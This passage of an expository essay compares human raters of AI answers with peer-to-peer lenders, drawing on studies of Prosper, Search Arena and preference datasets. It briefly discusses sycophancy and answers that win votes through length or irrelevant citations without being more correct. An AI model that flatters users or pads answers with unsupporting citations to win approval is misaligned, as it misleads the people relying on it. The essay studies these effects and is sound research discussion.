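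Soft information may have made up for some of this. In the lower categories, about 39% of what lenders inferred about the score came from material that the researchers had not coded, such as photographs and the content of stories. In the upper categories, such material made no clear contribution. The researchers measured its contribution indirectly, by removing the part of the interest rate that the coded facts could explain and examining the rest. *Words Matter*, a study of the language in Prosper listings, points out a weakness of this method in its appendix. If lenders react sharply to a third missed payment, for instance, but the equation assumes a smooth curve, some of that reaction stays in the unexplained part of the rate and looks like information from a photograph. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

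### What the unfunded listings would have shown

All the AUCs come from funded loans, because only funded loans can default. The researchers could measure the effect of this restriction only for the hidden score, which they had for every applicant. They estimated how much lenders inferred at 39% before correcting for the missing listings and 33% afterwards, so relying on funded loans made lenders look somewhat better than they were.

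They saw no reason why the restriction should favor lenders over the credit score in the AUC comparison, but it may. Lenders funded 30.9% of listings in the highest category and only 1.8% in the lowest. To get a loan, an applicant with a score of 530 probably needed more else in their favor, such as a steady job, than an applicant with a score of 800. Among funded borrowers, those with low scores would then tend to have strengths the score doesn't measure, and the score would predict default less well than it does among all applicants. Some of the lenders' 45% lead may come from this. The interest rate is less affected because it already reflects many of those strengths.

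### Cues that lenders weighted wrongly

Lenders can predict default well overall and still miss some cues. On Renrendai, one of China's largest peer-to-peer platforms, borrowers with higher incomes defaulted more often. Investors apparently missed this, as well as how age and education related to default. They paid more attention to the main factors in default, which were creditworthiness and the size and length of the loan.

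The best evidence about single cues on Prosper comes from photographs. Pope and Sydnor (2009), in *What's in a Picture?*, studied 110,333 listings from June 2006 to May 2007, of which lenders funded 9.3%. Research assistants recorded what each photograph showed without seeing the loan terms. Pope and Sydnor compared listings with similar credit profiles and followed the funded loans for 7 to 19 months. The ranges below come from two ways of estimating the same effect.

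| What the photograph showed | Chance of funding | Rate of default |
|---|---|---|
| Black borrower, compared with white | 2.4 to 3.2 percentage points lower | 36% higher |
| Single woman, compared with single man | 0.4 to 1.1 points higher | 14% higher |
| Signs of military involvement | 1.4 to 2.5 points higher | 49% higher |
| Person over 60, compared with 35 to 60 | 1.1 to 2.3 points lower | About the same |
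| Unhappy expression, compared with neutral | 1.6 to 1.8 points lower | 42% higher |

Few of the differences in default other than the one for race are statistically significant, so the other rows are only suggestive. If the estimates are right, lenders favored women and people with military ties, although both groups defaulted more, and avoided older borrowers, who did not default more.

Lenders made a different kind of error with race. Black borrowers who got loans paid 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more than white borrowers with similar credit profiles, but this did not cover the difference in default. The shortfall can be roughly estimated with the break-even rule from the Swiss example. If comparable white borrowers default at 10% a year, and Black borrowers at a rate 36% higher, the difference is 3.6 points. If a lender loses half the balance in a default, that difference would justify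 about 1.8 points of extra interest, more than twice the extra interest lenders charged. Over three years, lenders earned 7.3 to 8.6 percentage points less on loans to Black borrowers.

Pope and Sydnor stress that skin color does not cause default. They suggest that it was correlated with things lenders could not fully see, such as education and whether a borrower's family could help in a crisis. The explanation they consider perhaps most likely is that lenders knew the direction of this correlation but underestimated its strength. Some lenders may instead have judged the risk correctly and accepted a lower return because they wanted to lend to Black borrowers. We cannot tell from the returns alone which explanation is right. Either way, Black applicants were about 30% less likely to get a loan than white applicants with similar credit profiles. Pope and Sydnor reported the same pattern in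 the 2011 journal version.

Lenders seem to have made much better use of another impression from photographs, how trustworthy the borrower looked. Duarte, Siegel and Young (2009), in *Trust and Credit*, paid 25 online workers to rate how trustworthy the people in each photograph looked and how likely they were to repay $100, without showing the workers any financial data. Loans to people in the most trustworthy-looking quarter had a default rate about a third lower than other loans, and the difference was similar after the researchers accounted for credit grade, income and demographics. A trustworthy-looking borrower attracted about five more bids and could offer a rate 1.82 percentage points lower with the same chance of funding. Under the same assumptions as before, cutting a yearly default risk of 10% by a third would justify a rate about 1.65 points lower. This crude calculation suggests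 that lenders gave the cue roughly the right weight.

Like AI raters, the workers were paid a small amount to score something they could not check. Their success is some evidence that people can judge such things without their own money at stake, at least when researchers average 25 opinions.

The evidence on beauty is less settled. Ravina's *Love & Loans* (2025) finds that beautiful applicants were more likely to get a loan, paid similar rates to average-looking borrowers, and defaulted more often. If so, lenders were wrong to favor them. But the finding on default has changed between drafts. According to *Words Matter*, the 2019 version found beautiful borrowers just as likely to default as others. The 2008 draft found more defaults, but it counted loans one month late as defaults. Duarte and colleagues point out that it relied on 161 loans, none of which had defaulted. They found no link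 between attractiveness and funding once they accounted for how trustworthy a borrower looked.

Ravina's results on race have also changed. In the 2019 version, Ravina reported that Black and white borrowers paid similar rates. In the 2025 version, Ravina reported that Black borrowers paid more and defaulted more, as Pope and Sydnor had found. The 2025 version also reports that Black borrowers with more racially prejudiced lenders were less likely to be funded and paid higher rates, though they were no more likely to default than other applicants. Lenders may therefore have charged too little for risk on average, while some also charged Black borrowers extra that risk did not explain.

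The stories in listings could also mislead lenders. Herzenstein, Sonenshein and Dholakia (2011), in *Tell Me a Good Story and I May Lend You Money*, counted how many identities borrowers claimed, such as being trustworthy, hardworking or religious. Borrowers who claimed more of them attracted more funding and repaid less often. *Words Matter* notes that this study controlled for credit grade but for little else in the credit report, so part of the effect may reflect finances that lenders could see. It also describes a 2012 study by Michels, who counted concrete disclosures, including income, monthly expenses and the reason for a poor credit history. Nobody verified these disclosures or the identity claims, but borrowers who disclosed more paid lower interest rates and defaulted less often.

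### How both results can hold in one market

Lenders could misread several cues and still predict default fairly well, because an error on a minor cue costs little accuracy. Suppose repayment depends on two unrelated cues, and past delinquencies matter five times as much as a photograph. The correct weights are 1 and 0.2, but lenders get the photograph backwards and use 1 and −0.2. If both cues vary equally, matching is:

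G = (1 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (1² + 0.2²) = 0.96 / 1.04 = 0.92

Lenders would lose only 8% of the accuracy of perfect weights, but they would be unfair to every borrower whose photograph they held against them. Prosper's lenders fell 13% short of the statistical model, which is enough to allow for several errors of this kind. Similarly, raters could usually pick the better of two answers and still reward a feature that makes answers worse.

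A cue can also improve the ranking when lenders give it too little weight. Lenders charged Black borrowers somewhat higher interest rates, which brought the order of the rates closer to the order of the risks, though the increase was less than half of what the rough calculation would justify. The AUC reflects the improved order but not the shortfall in rates.

Most of Pope and Sydnor's loans came before those that Iyer and colleagues studied, so some of the errors might have disappeared as lenders gained experience. *Do Social Networks Solve Information Problems for Peer-to-Peer Lending?*, another study of Prosper, reports that many lenders chose loans badly at first but learned over time. But Pope and Sydnor found that lenders' response to race changed little between the first and second halves of the year they studied. Lenders' overall predictions did not improve either. They achieved about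 95% of the model's gain over guessing before the end of October 2007 and about 85% after it. Prosper introduced suggested maximum rates and a new form of automatic bidding then, and the financial crisis followed, so the decline is not clear evidence that lenders' own judgement got worse.

An AUC depends only on the order of the interest rates, so it would have been the same if every lender had charged five percentage points more and the same borrowers had defaulted. Prosper's lenders may have ranked borrowers well and still charged nearly all of them too little. Pope and Sydnor estimated that lenders earned only 3.1 to 5.3% a year after defaults on loans with an average interest rate of 18%, even on the generous assumption that every borrower who was up to date would keep paying. Raters who choose between two answers cannot make this kind of mistake, because they only rank the answers.

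## Which features of an answer sway human raters

If raters judge answers the way Prosper's and Cashare's lenders judged borrowers, a short list of visible features should predict much of what they choose. The 23 features that Sharma and colleagues tested fit this expectation, predicting 71.3% of picks. The study became well known in 2023 for finding that an answer was more likely to be picked if it agreed with views the user had expressed. This helped explain sycophancy, the tendency of models trained on such picks to side with the user even when the user is wrong.

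Sharma and colleagues decided in advance which features to look for. This is safer with loans than with answers, because loan listings have much the same fields for every borrower, while almost any feature of a page of prose might sway a reader. A researcher's list may therefore leave out an important one.

### Finding the features in the data

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) derives the features from the data. It analyzes seven preference datasets and concentrates on five. On LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, users vote between answers from two anonymous models. HH-RLHF records which answers people chose when comparing them for helpfulness and harmlessness. In PRISM and Community Alignment, participants talked to models about values and contested topics. The Reddit dataset contains pairs of comments, and the one with far more upvotes counts as the winner.

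A language model first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers in which texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Subtracting one answer's numbers from the other's captures how the two differ, but nobody can read the result directly. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, therefore learns to rebuild each difference from a handful of features. It has 32 features per dataset and uses an average of four per pair.

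Another language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in a phrase, such as "uses emojis". The researchers test each phrase by having a language model apply it to 300 other pairs, and keep it only if the results track the feature. About 20 of the 32 phrases per dataset passed. A logistic regression then estimates how each feature relates to the picks, holding the difference in length constant.

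The first steps do not use the raters' picks, so they also show what a dataset can measure. Raters can only show a preference where the answers differ, just as lenders at Cashare could not have shown what they thought of home ownership if every borrower had owned a home. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instructions, but PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, and they differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, and these differed more in content.

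### How much a short list predicts

Movva and colleagues compared their features with a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same picks. They measured both by AUC, using won and lost comparisons instead of repaid and defaulted loans.

| Dataset | AUC of reward model | AUC of features | Features' share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
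| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |

The average share across these five datasets is 67%. The expectation from lending holds up very well on LMArena, and it does so without the features using the question, because the embeddings cover only the answers. Adding the question to the embeddings raised their AUC on LMArena only from 0.712 to 0.713. The question can often be inferred from the answer, but a predictor that isn't given the question can't easily check whether the answer is right.

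However, the 93% applies only to the predictable part of the picks, which is small. Under the usual assumption that scores are normally distributed, an AUC of 0.70 corresponds to an R² of about 12%, compared with the 54% that Dietrich and Wernli reached for Cashare's interest rates. Part of this gap arises because a pick is one person's choice between two options, while a Cashare rate is a number that up to 20 lenders helped to set. Much of the R² for Cashare's rates also came from loan terms and the economy.

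The unpredicted part of raters' choices may reflect random error, personal taste or real knowledge. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. Correctness therefore probably influenced raters less than usual on the remaining questions. A reward model of 3 billion parameters also has limited knowledge, so both methods would often fail to predict the choice of a rater who spotted a subtle mistake. In the lens model, this kind of insight raises C.

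Movva and colleagues suggest that the large gap on HH-RLHF may partly reflect whether an answer was correct for its particular question. When they let the embeddings of question and answer interact, the AUC rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

The features also partly match the reasons raters give for their choices. Some participants in Community Alignment wrote down why they preferred an answer. In a sample of 5,000 picks, a language model matched 60% of these explanations to at least one of the pair's four active features, and 33% to at least one of four inactive features chosen at random.

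### What wins votes, and where

The table gives some of the effects, in percentage points. Each figure is an answer's chance of winning when it has more of the feature than its rival, minus its chance when it has less. For example, the effect of formatting is 19 points, so if two answers are otherwise evenly matched, the formatted one wins about 59.5% of the time and the plain one 40.5%.

| Dataset | Feature | Effect on chance of winning |
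|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes environmental sustainability | −34 |
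| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

Raters across the datasets favored direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. In Community Alignment, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 points, though Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the raters there preferred paragraphs. Most features seem to matter little. In an earlier version of the paper, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) listed 22 features with reliable descriptions on LMArena, of which only seven had a statistically significant relation to the votes.

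To compare the datasets directly, the researchers had a language model look for the same dozen features in 10,000 pairs from each. Several features helped answers in some datasets and hurt them in others. Flippant jokes won votes on Reddit and LMArena but lost them in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped a lot on LMArena but hurt more than any other feature tested in PRISM. Critical answers that emphasized harms did well on Reddit and badly in Community Alignment, so raters do not reward agreeable answers in every dataset.

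We would not expect such reversals among lenders. Every lender wants the money back, so a fact that makes repayment more likely should lower the interest rate on any platform. Raters have no such shared goal. The questions also differ between datasets, but it seems unlikely that a joke would be a sign of truth on Reddit and of error in HH-RLHF, so the two groups of raters probably wanted different things.

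The sustainability result shows that a coefficient alone does not establish what raters prefer. About 75% of the raters in Community Alignment placed themselves in the political center or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. For instance, someone who asked for help with building a website got advice about hosting companies that use renewable energy. Raters were apparently rejecting irrelevant answers, and mentions of sustainability happened to coincide with irrelevance in this dataset.

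### Length in the Bradley–Terry model

Researchers can also add a visible feature to the Bradley–Terry model that ranks the models on a public leaderboard. The usual equation then gains one term:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B + β·d)))

Here s_A and s_B are the two models' scores. In the new term, d measures how much more of the feature A's answer has than B's, and β is the feature's Bradley–Terry coefficient. Researchers normalize d, usually by its standard deviation, so that d = 1 is a difference of typical size.

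Tianle Li and colleagues applied this method to Chatbot Arena in 2024 and estimated a length coefficient of about 0.25. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used it in *Search Arena* to study a newer part of the same website, where the models search the web and cite what they find. They collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025. The site hid the models' names and randomized which answer appeared on the left, so neither reputation nor position should explain the results.

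They estimated a length coefficient of 0.334. If two models are equally strong, the one whose answer is one unit longer wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.334)), or 58%. If its answer is two units longer, the probability is 66%. A model that scores 1 point below its rival wins 27% of the time when their answers are equally long and 34% when its own is one unit longer.

| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning with a one-unit advantage |
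|---|---|---|
| Length, Chatbot Arena | 0.25 | 56% |
| Length, Search Arena | 0.334 | 58% |
| Length, Search Arena, factual lookups only | 0.156 | 54% |
| Number of citations, Search Arena | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citing Wikipedia, Search Arena | −0.071 | 48% |

None of these effects decides a vote by itself, but they matter for a leaderboard because one model may write longer answers than another across thousands of comparisons. Fitting β together with the scores estimates how the models would rank if their answers were equally long. When Miroyan and colleagues adjusted for length, number of citations and type of source, the models' scores moved closer together, especially among Perplexity's three strongest models.

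The adjusted scores can differ from the models' true quality. If one model writes more because it covers an important exception that others leave out, the adjustment will credit part of that merit to length rather than to the model. Miroyan and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with citations, which may go along with better coverage and more accurate facts.

### Citations that do not support the claim

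A citation has an advantage over most other features because a third party can check it. Miroyan and colleagues took about 800 conversations, matched each claim in the answers with its citations, and collected the cited web pages. A language model then judged whether each page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. The researchers counted the supporting, contradicting and irrelevant citations in each answer and added the counts to the Bradley–Terry model.

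Irrelevant citations improved a model's chance of winning almost as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit lead in either type of citation raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no statistically significant effect. The irrelevant cases included invented connections, sources on a neighboring topic, and claims that went slightly beyond the source.

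If users had checked the sources against the text, irrelevant citations should have gained few votes and contradicting ones should have lost votes. Because 0.29 and 0.27 are nearly equal, it seems that users mostly noticed that a citation was there. In lens model terms, they gave almost the same weight to a cue that bears on the truth and to one that hardly does, which lowers G.

This evidence has some limits. Human experts checked only a subset of the language model's labels. If the model mislabeled many citations, it would have mixed the supporting and irrelevant groups and brought their coefficients closer. Answers with more citations of any kind also tend to make more claims, and users may have liked the claims. Finally, 800 conversations may contain too few contradicting citations to detect a penalty.

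Users cared somewhat about which sites an answer cited. Among answers with the same number of citations, those that cited technology sites, blogs and social media did slightly better, and those that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. Judging from the losing answers that cited Wikipedia, users may have had sensible reasons for preferring other answers. Some had asked about recent events, which an encyclopedia covers poorly, and some of the Wikipedia articles were too broad for the question.

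*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) examined 1,534 Search Arena votes in which both answers cited at least one news outlet. Neither the outlets' quality ratings nor their political leaning had a statistically significant relation to the votes. In this smaller set, answer length was still significantly related to the votes but the number of citations was not, so the number of citations may have a weaker effect when both answers already cite the news.

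This result fits the idea that users seldom look closely at sources, but it does not show that they would accept bad ones. Between 90% and 96% of the news citations, depending on the company, went to outlets that Yang classed as high quality, so most users had little chance to reject an answer for poor sources.

All of these coefficients describe correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues say of their own. An experiment by Li and Aral (2025), which Yang cites, gives more direct evidence. Adding citations made people trust answers more, whether or not the citations were valid or relevant.

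### How people read before they choose

Votes show which answer a person chose, but not how they chose it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked what participants read by blurring the text, so that they had to move the mouse over the words to see them. They recruited 300 people on the crowdsourcing site Prolific and used 1,000 answer pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Each participant earned $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, which meant reading 3,000 to 3,500 words of questions and answers.

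Participants often decided before they reached the end of an answer. They rarely skipped words at the beginning but skipped more as the answer went on. They also skipped more of the answer they rejected, an average of 22 words compared with 16 in the one they chose. About half the time they reread something. They returned to the chosen answer in 38% of cases and to the rejected one in 25%, and the chosen answer was usually the last thing they reread. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check before submitting.

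These habits are reasonable when one answer is plainly worse from its first sentence. They are riskier when an answer's quality depends on a detail near the end, such as a wrong dose in the last step of a treatment. A rater who stops early will miss that detail, and rereading only the favorite won't reveal anything missed in the rejected answer. The habits may also help explain why raters favor formatted and longer answers, since a reader can see both features at a glance, but the study did not test this.

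Participants did not agree much, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With two equally common options, this means that two people made the same pick about five times out of eight. Those who disagreed read slightly more slowly and went back and forth between the answers more often, which suggests that they found the choice hard. They read about the same share of the words as those who agreed.

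de Langis and colleagues did not measure whether the picks were correct, so the study cannot show that partial reading leads to worse choices. Some participants also complained that the blurred text slowed them down. People may skip less when they can read normally.

In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators tried over three rounds to judge chatbot answers separately on qualities such as correctness, relevance and consistency. They often conflated these qualities, and they relied more on fluency and structure as the tasks grew denser. The last round included questions about things that did not exist. When asked about an invented "AI & Democracy Summit" in Brussels, Google's Gemini described its outcomes and cited credible sources that covered only the general topics, not the event.

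The study had only three evaluators, all from the research team, and the team changed both the questions and the scoring forms between rounds. The shift toward surface cues could therefore come from tiredness, harder questions or a different form. The study still illustrates how a well-sourced answer can look credible when its subject is fictitious.

### A sign of correctness, or something people like?

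A rater who prefers the longer of two answers about a drug's side effects may be using length as a cue for correctness, because the writer of the longer answer seems to know more. Or the rater may like fuller explanations and would choose the longer answer even knowing that both were equally correct.

In a simple model, the coefficient for length is the sum of both influences:

β = k·c + t

Here c is how strongly the rater takes length as a sign of correctness, k is how much the rater cares about correctness, and t is how much the rater likes length for its own sake. A rater with k·c = 0.33 and t = 0 will vote the same way as one with k·c = 0 and t = 0.33. Collecting more votes will therefore make the estimate of β more precise, but it will never separate k·c from t.

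The reason people prefer long answers matters to anyone who trains a model on their votes. If people like length itself, a model that writes long answers gives them something they want. But if they use length as a sign of correctness, a model can learn to write longer answers that are no more correct, and its users will be worse off by their own standards.

Raters may ignore length altogether. Longer answers may contain more useful facts, and if raters respond to those facts, length would get a positive coefficient only because it accompanies them. Sustainability likewise got a negative coefficient because it accompanied irrelevance.

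Both explanations predict a coefficient below 0.334 for factual lookups, so the lower coefficient there does not help us choose between them. Users may rely less on length for these questions because they can more easily tell whether a name or date is right, which would mean they use length as a cue on other questions. But someone who asks when a painter was born may simply want a short answer.

An experiment can separate a liking for length itself from the use of length as a cue to correctness. Researchers would take an answer that specialists have confirmed to be correct and write a longer version that makes the same claims. They would show both versions to two groups of raters and tell only one group that both are correct. If the informed raters still prefer the longer version, they like length for its own sake. If the uninformed raters choose it more often than the informed raters do,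 the difference comes from using length as a cue. For example, if 58% of the uninformed raters and 52% of the informed ones chose the longer version, the cue would account for six of the eight points above an even split. This assumes that the informed raters believe what they are told.

A simpler method is to ask each rater which answer they prefer and which is more likely to be correct. But people may answer both questions the same way out of habit, as Oliveira and colleagues' evaluators tended to merge their criteria. Li and Aral's experiment came closer to isolating the cue, because it changed the citations and measured trust rather than liking. Its result suggests that people treat citations at least partly as a sign of credibility.

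Both designs can use answers that the rater cannot check, but the version that reveals which answers are correct requires someone else to have checked them. For questions that nobody can yet check, researchers would have to assume that raters use the same cues in the same way as they do for checked questions.

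## What a signal costs the sender

Raters are right to treat length or citations as a sign of correctness only if wrong answers are less likely to have them. That depends largely on how much effort these features take to produce. If a feature is as easy to add to a wrong answer as to a right one, nothing keeps it out of wrong answers. Economists first worked out this idea for people who want something from a stranger, such as job applicants and borrowers.

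### When a signal deserves belief

Michael Spence's 1973 example of a signal was education. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is but can see whether they have a degree. If less able people find a degree harder to get, the employer can infer something about ability from it, even if the courses taught nothing useful.

The same reasoning works for loans. In an invented example, half of all borrowers are good risks and half are bad. Each wants $10,000 for a year. Lenders would charge a good borrower 8% and a bad one 16%, but they can't tell them apart, so they charge everyone 12%. An accountant then offers to examine borrowers' finances and write a reference. A good borrower has orderly papers and pays $300. A bad borrower would have to spend $1,000 on making the papers look orderly. Anyone whom lenders believe to be good saves $800 in interest compared with someone they believe to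 be bad, so only good borrowers buy the reference:

cost to a good borrower < gain from being believed < cost to a bad borrower

$300 < $800 < $1,000

Lenders can then trust the reference, even if they never look at the papers themselves.

If the reference costs everyone $300, bad borrowers buy it too, lenders learn nothing from it, and the rate returns to 12%. Borrowers keep buying it because lenders would assume that anyone without one was a bad risk and charge them $400 more. An expensive signal can therefore be worthless, because its value depends on the difference in cost between good and bad senders.

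Even a signal that works can be wasteful. With the original prices, a good borrower pays $800 in interest and $300 for the reference, a total of $1,100, compared with the $1,200 everyone paid before. But if 80% of borrowers were good, the common rate without references would be only 9.6%, or $960. Good borrowers would then be worse off with references, yet each would keep buying one for fear of being taken for a bad risk.

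Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and cannot be verified. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that how much such messages can convey depends on how closely the two sides' interests align. Suppose a mechanic knows how much work a car needs on a scale from 0 to 100. The owner wants exactly that much, and the mechanic would like to do 10 points more. The owner can't believe a precise figure, because the mechanic would inflate it. But the mechanic can credibly distinguish a small job (below 30) from a big one (above 30). If every level of need is equally likely, the owner will order 15 points of work for a small job and 65 for a big one. When the car needs exactly 30, the mechanic would like to do 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The mechanic therefore prefers the smaller order when the need is below 30 and the larger one when it is above, and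 has no reason to mislabel the job. If the mechanic wanted to do 25 points more than necessary, the owner couldn't believe even this rough message.

Borrowers are in a worse position than the mechanic, because both good and bad borrowers want the lowest rate they can get. If writing "I always pay my debts" lowered the rate, everyone would write it, so lenders who understood this would ignore the sentence.

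### The borrower's maximum rate

On Prosper, borrowers had to state the highest interest rate they would accept. This limit could work as a signal, like the accountant's reference. A low limit suggested that the borrower could borrow elsewhere, and it carried a real risk of getting no loan.

For example, suppose a maximum rate of 12% gives a borrower a 40% chance of a loan, at an average rate of 10%. A maximum rate of 20% gives a 70% chance, at an average rate of 14%. Suppose also that one borrower could get a bank loan at 15%, and a second has only a credit card at 30%. The table shows how much interest each can expect to save, in percentage points, counting a failed listing as zero.

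| Borrower's alternative | Maximum of 12% | Maximum of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Bank loan at 15% | 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 |
| Credit card at 30% | 0.4 × 20 = 8.0 | 0.7 × 16 = 11.2 |

The first borrower does better with the low maximum and the second with the high one. If people with access to bank loans also tend to repay more reliably, the maximum a borrower chooses can help lenders judge how likely that borrower is to repay.

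Kawai, Onishi and Uetake (2021), in *Signaling in Online Credit Markets*, tested this on Prosper listings from May to October 2008. They focused on the top four credit grades because many borrowers in the lower grades asked for the legal limit of 36%. As the theory requires, borrowers with a higher maximum were more likely to get a loan, but lenders wanted about 0.46 percentage points more interest from them for each extra point on the maximum.

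Borrowers with a higher maximum rate also defaulted more. Among borrowers who paid the same final rate, each extra point on the maximum went with a 0.41-point higher chance of default, so the burden of interest payments can't explain the difference. Loans with a higher maximum also earned lenders less at the same final rate, which suggests that lenders had not charged enough for the extra risk it signaled.

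Borrowers might have avoided the cost by posting a low maximum first and trying again with a higher one if they failed. This seems to have been uncommon. Only about 20% of those who failed to get a loan posted another listing, and the median borrower who did so kept the same maximum.

Iyer and colleagues also found that lenders paid attention to the maximum. It accounted for 19% of what lenders inferred about the hidden credit score, making it the second most useful of 40 variables. Its share was 34% in the lower credit categories and 10% in the upper ones. Iyer and colleagues suspect this was because the signal was credible, but they did not have the data to establish it.

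Still, the maximum improved predictions of default only slightly. When Iyer and colleagues added it to a statistical model with all the standard financial data, the AUC rose from 0.7103 to 0.7135. Adding the other coded facts in the listing instead raised it to 0.7133, so most of the information in the maximum was also available elsewhere.

People with no money at stake also correctly took a higher maximum as a bad sign, but they gave it little weight. Kawai and colleagues showed real listings to online workers and asked them to score each borrower's creditworthiness from 1 to 7. They changed the maximum at random, so nothing else in the listing could explain its effect. A typical increase in the maximum lowered the score by about 0.04 points, compared with a gap of about 0.4 points between grades AA and A.

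### Was the signal worth its cost?

Kawai and colleagues then built a model of borrowers and lenders, fitted it to the data, and used it to simulate three markets. In the first, borrowers keep their maximum secret. In the second, they publish it, as on Prosper. In the third, lenders know each borrower's risk. The table gives the combined gain to borrowers and lenders per listing. The last column shows how much of the loss from hidden information publishing the maximum recovers.

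| Credit grade | Secret maximum | Public maximum | Known risk | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | $288 | $396 | $427 | 78% |
| A | $729 | $777 | $795 | 74% |
| B | $360 | $369 | $386 | 35% |
| C | $321 | $311 | $341 | −53% |

The signal recovers most of the loss in grade AA but makes matters worse in grade C. To stand out from riskier borrowers, reliable ones have to post a lower maximum than they would really accept, which prevents some loans that would have benefited both sides. When borrowers are much alike, as in the example where 80% were good, lenders learn too little from the signal to make up for those lost loans.

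The estimates for grades B and C are uncertain because the public maximum changes the total by only about $10 for each grade, while the standard errors of the totals range from $13 to $59. The result for AA is much more certain, although it still depends on the model's assumptions about how borrowers and lenders behave. The 2022 journal version by Kawai and colleagues reports that signaling restores up to 78% of the loss.

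### Stories and promises

Borrowers could add a sentence to a loan listing with almost no effort, and nobody checked whether it was true. Yet in *Do Unverifiable Disclosures Matter?*, Michels found that each additional unverifiable disclosure was associated with an interest rate 1.27 percentage points lower and 8% more bidding. If a default costs the lender half the balance, that discount makes sense only if the borrower is about 2.5 percentage points less likely to default each year.

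Borrowers who disclosed more also defaulted less often, so these lenders' response to disclosure was at least in the right direction. Disclosing may have involved some risk and effort for the borrower. A false figure for income or monthly expenses might have clashed with the verified part of the listing, and writing out one's expenses takes some order and patience, which may be easier for people who manage their money well.

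Herzenstein and colleagues counted vaguer identity claims, in which borrowers described themselves as trustworthy, successful, hardworking, moral, religious or in economic hardship. Borrowers made about one and a half of these claims on average, and those who made more got more funding but repaid less often.

Lenders also responded to the wrong claims. According to estimates in Dietrich and Wernli's review of earlier research, borrowers who called themselves trustworthy received 33% more funding and those who called themselves successful received 23% more, and both groups paid lower interest rates. The other four identities had no significant effect. But Herzenstein and colleagues report that claims of trustworthiness and success were less informative about repayment than claims of morality or hardship. Anyone can claim to be trustworthy, and a borrower with a poor record has the most reason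 to. Few people would invent a divorce that ruined their credit, since it would hardly make them look safer to lend to.

According to *How accounts shape lending decisions through fostering perceived trustworthiness*, lenders were more willing to lend when borrowers explained a past problem and either admitted or denied responsibility for it. A laboratory experiment suggested that such accounts made borrowers seem more trustworthy. Two years later, however, the loans with these accounts had performed worse. By contrast, Duarte and colleagues found that borrowers who looked trustworthy in their photographs defaulted less. This may be because borrowers can tailor an explanation to the reader more easily than a face, although they could also choose a flattering photograph.

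In theory, lenders should have ignored claims that cost the sender nothing, but they did not. We can therefore use the theory to judge when a cue deserves belief, but not to predict when people will believe it.

A story can also reveal things its writer did not intend. *When Words Sweat* used text-mining and machine learning on more than 18,000 Prosper loan requests and found that the wording helped predict repayment even after accounting for finances and demographics. Borrowers who later defaulted were more likely to mention God or their family, plead for help, and use words about the short term. These words were useful because borrowers did not know they were revealing anything; a borrower who knew could easily leave the words out.

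### Friends who put something at risk

Prosper members could name each other as friends, endorse each other's listings and bid on each other's loans. A friend's support could be a stronger signal than a story, because it requires a second person who knows the borrower. A friend who also bids loses money if the borrower defaults. A reliable borrower should find such a friend more easily than an unreliable one would.

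*Judging Borrowers by the Company They Keep*, by Lin, Prabhala and Viswanathan, reports that borrowers with online friends were more likely to get a loan, paid lower rates and defaulted less. The size of these effects depended heavily on who the friends were and what role they played. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Networks as Signaling Mechanisms*, found that it mattered how verifiable and visible the relationship was, while the mere structure of a borrower's network mattered little or not at all.

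In *The Information Value of Online Social Networks*, Freedman and Jin also found that borrowers with social ties got more loans and lower rates on a leading peer-to-peer lending site. However, most of these borrowers were more likely to pay late or default. Freedman and Jin argue that lenders did not fully understand what the ties meant.

The two results may be compatible if most ties were easy to form. Accepting a stranger as an online friend takes a click, so a bad borrower can collect such friends as easily as a good borrower can. A friend who lends money is harder to get. Lenders who rewarded both kinds of friend would have been right only about the friends who lent money.

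### When anyone can write a good letter

A signal can lose its value when technology makes it easy to send. A cover letter used to show an employer that the applicant had read the job description and spent time on a reply. Writing one was easier for someone who understood the work, and more worthwhile for someone with a real chance of getting the job. A chatbot can now write a tailored letter for anyone in seconds.

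Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this change on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short jobs. They measured how closely each application was tailored to the job. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications before language models became available, but not afterwards.

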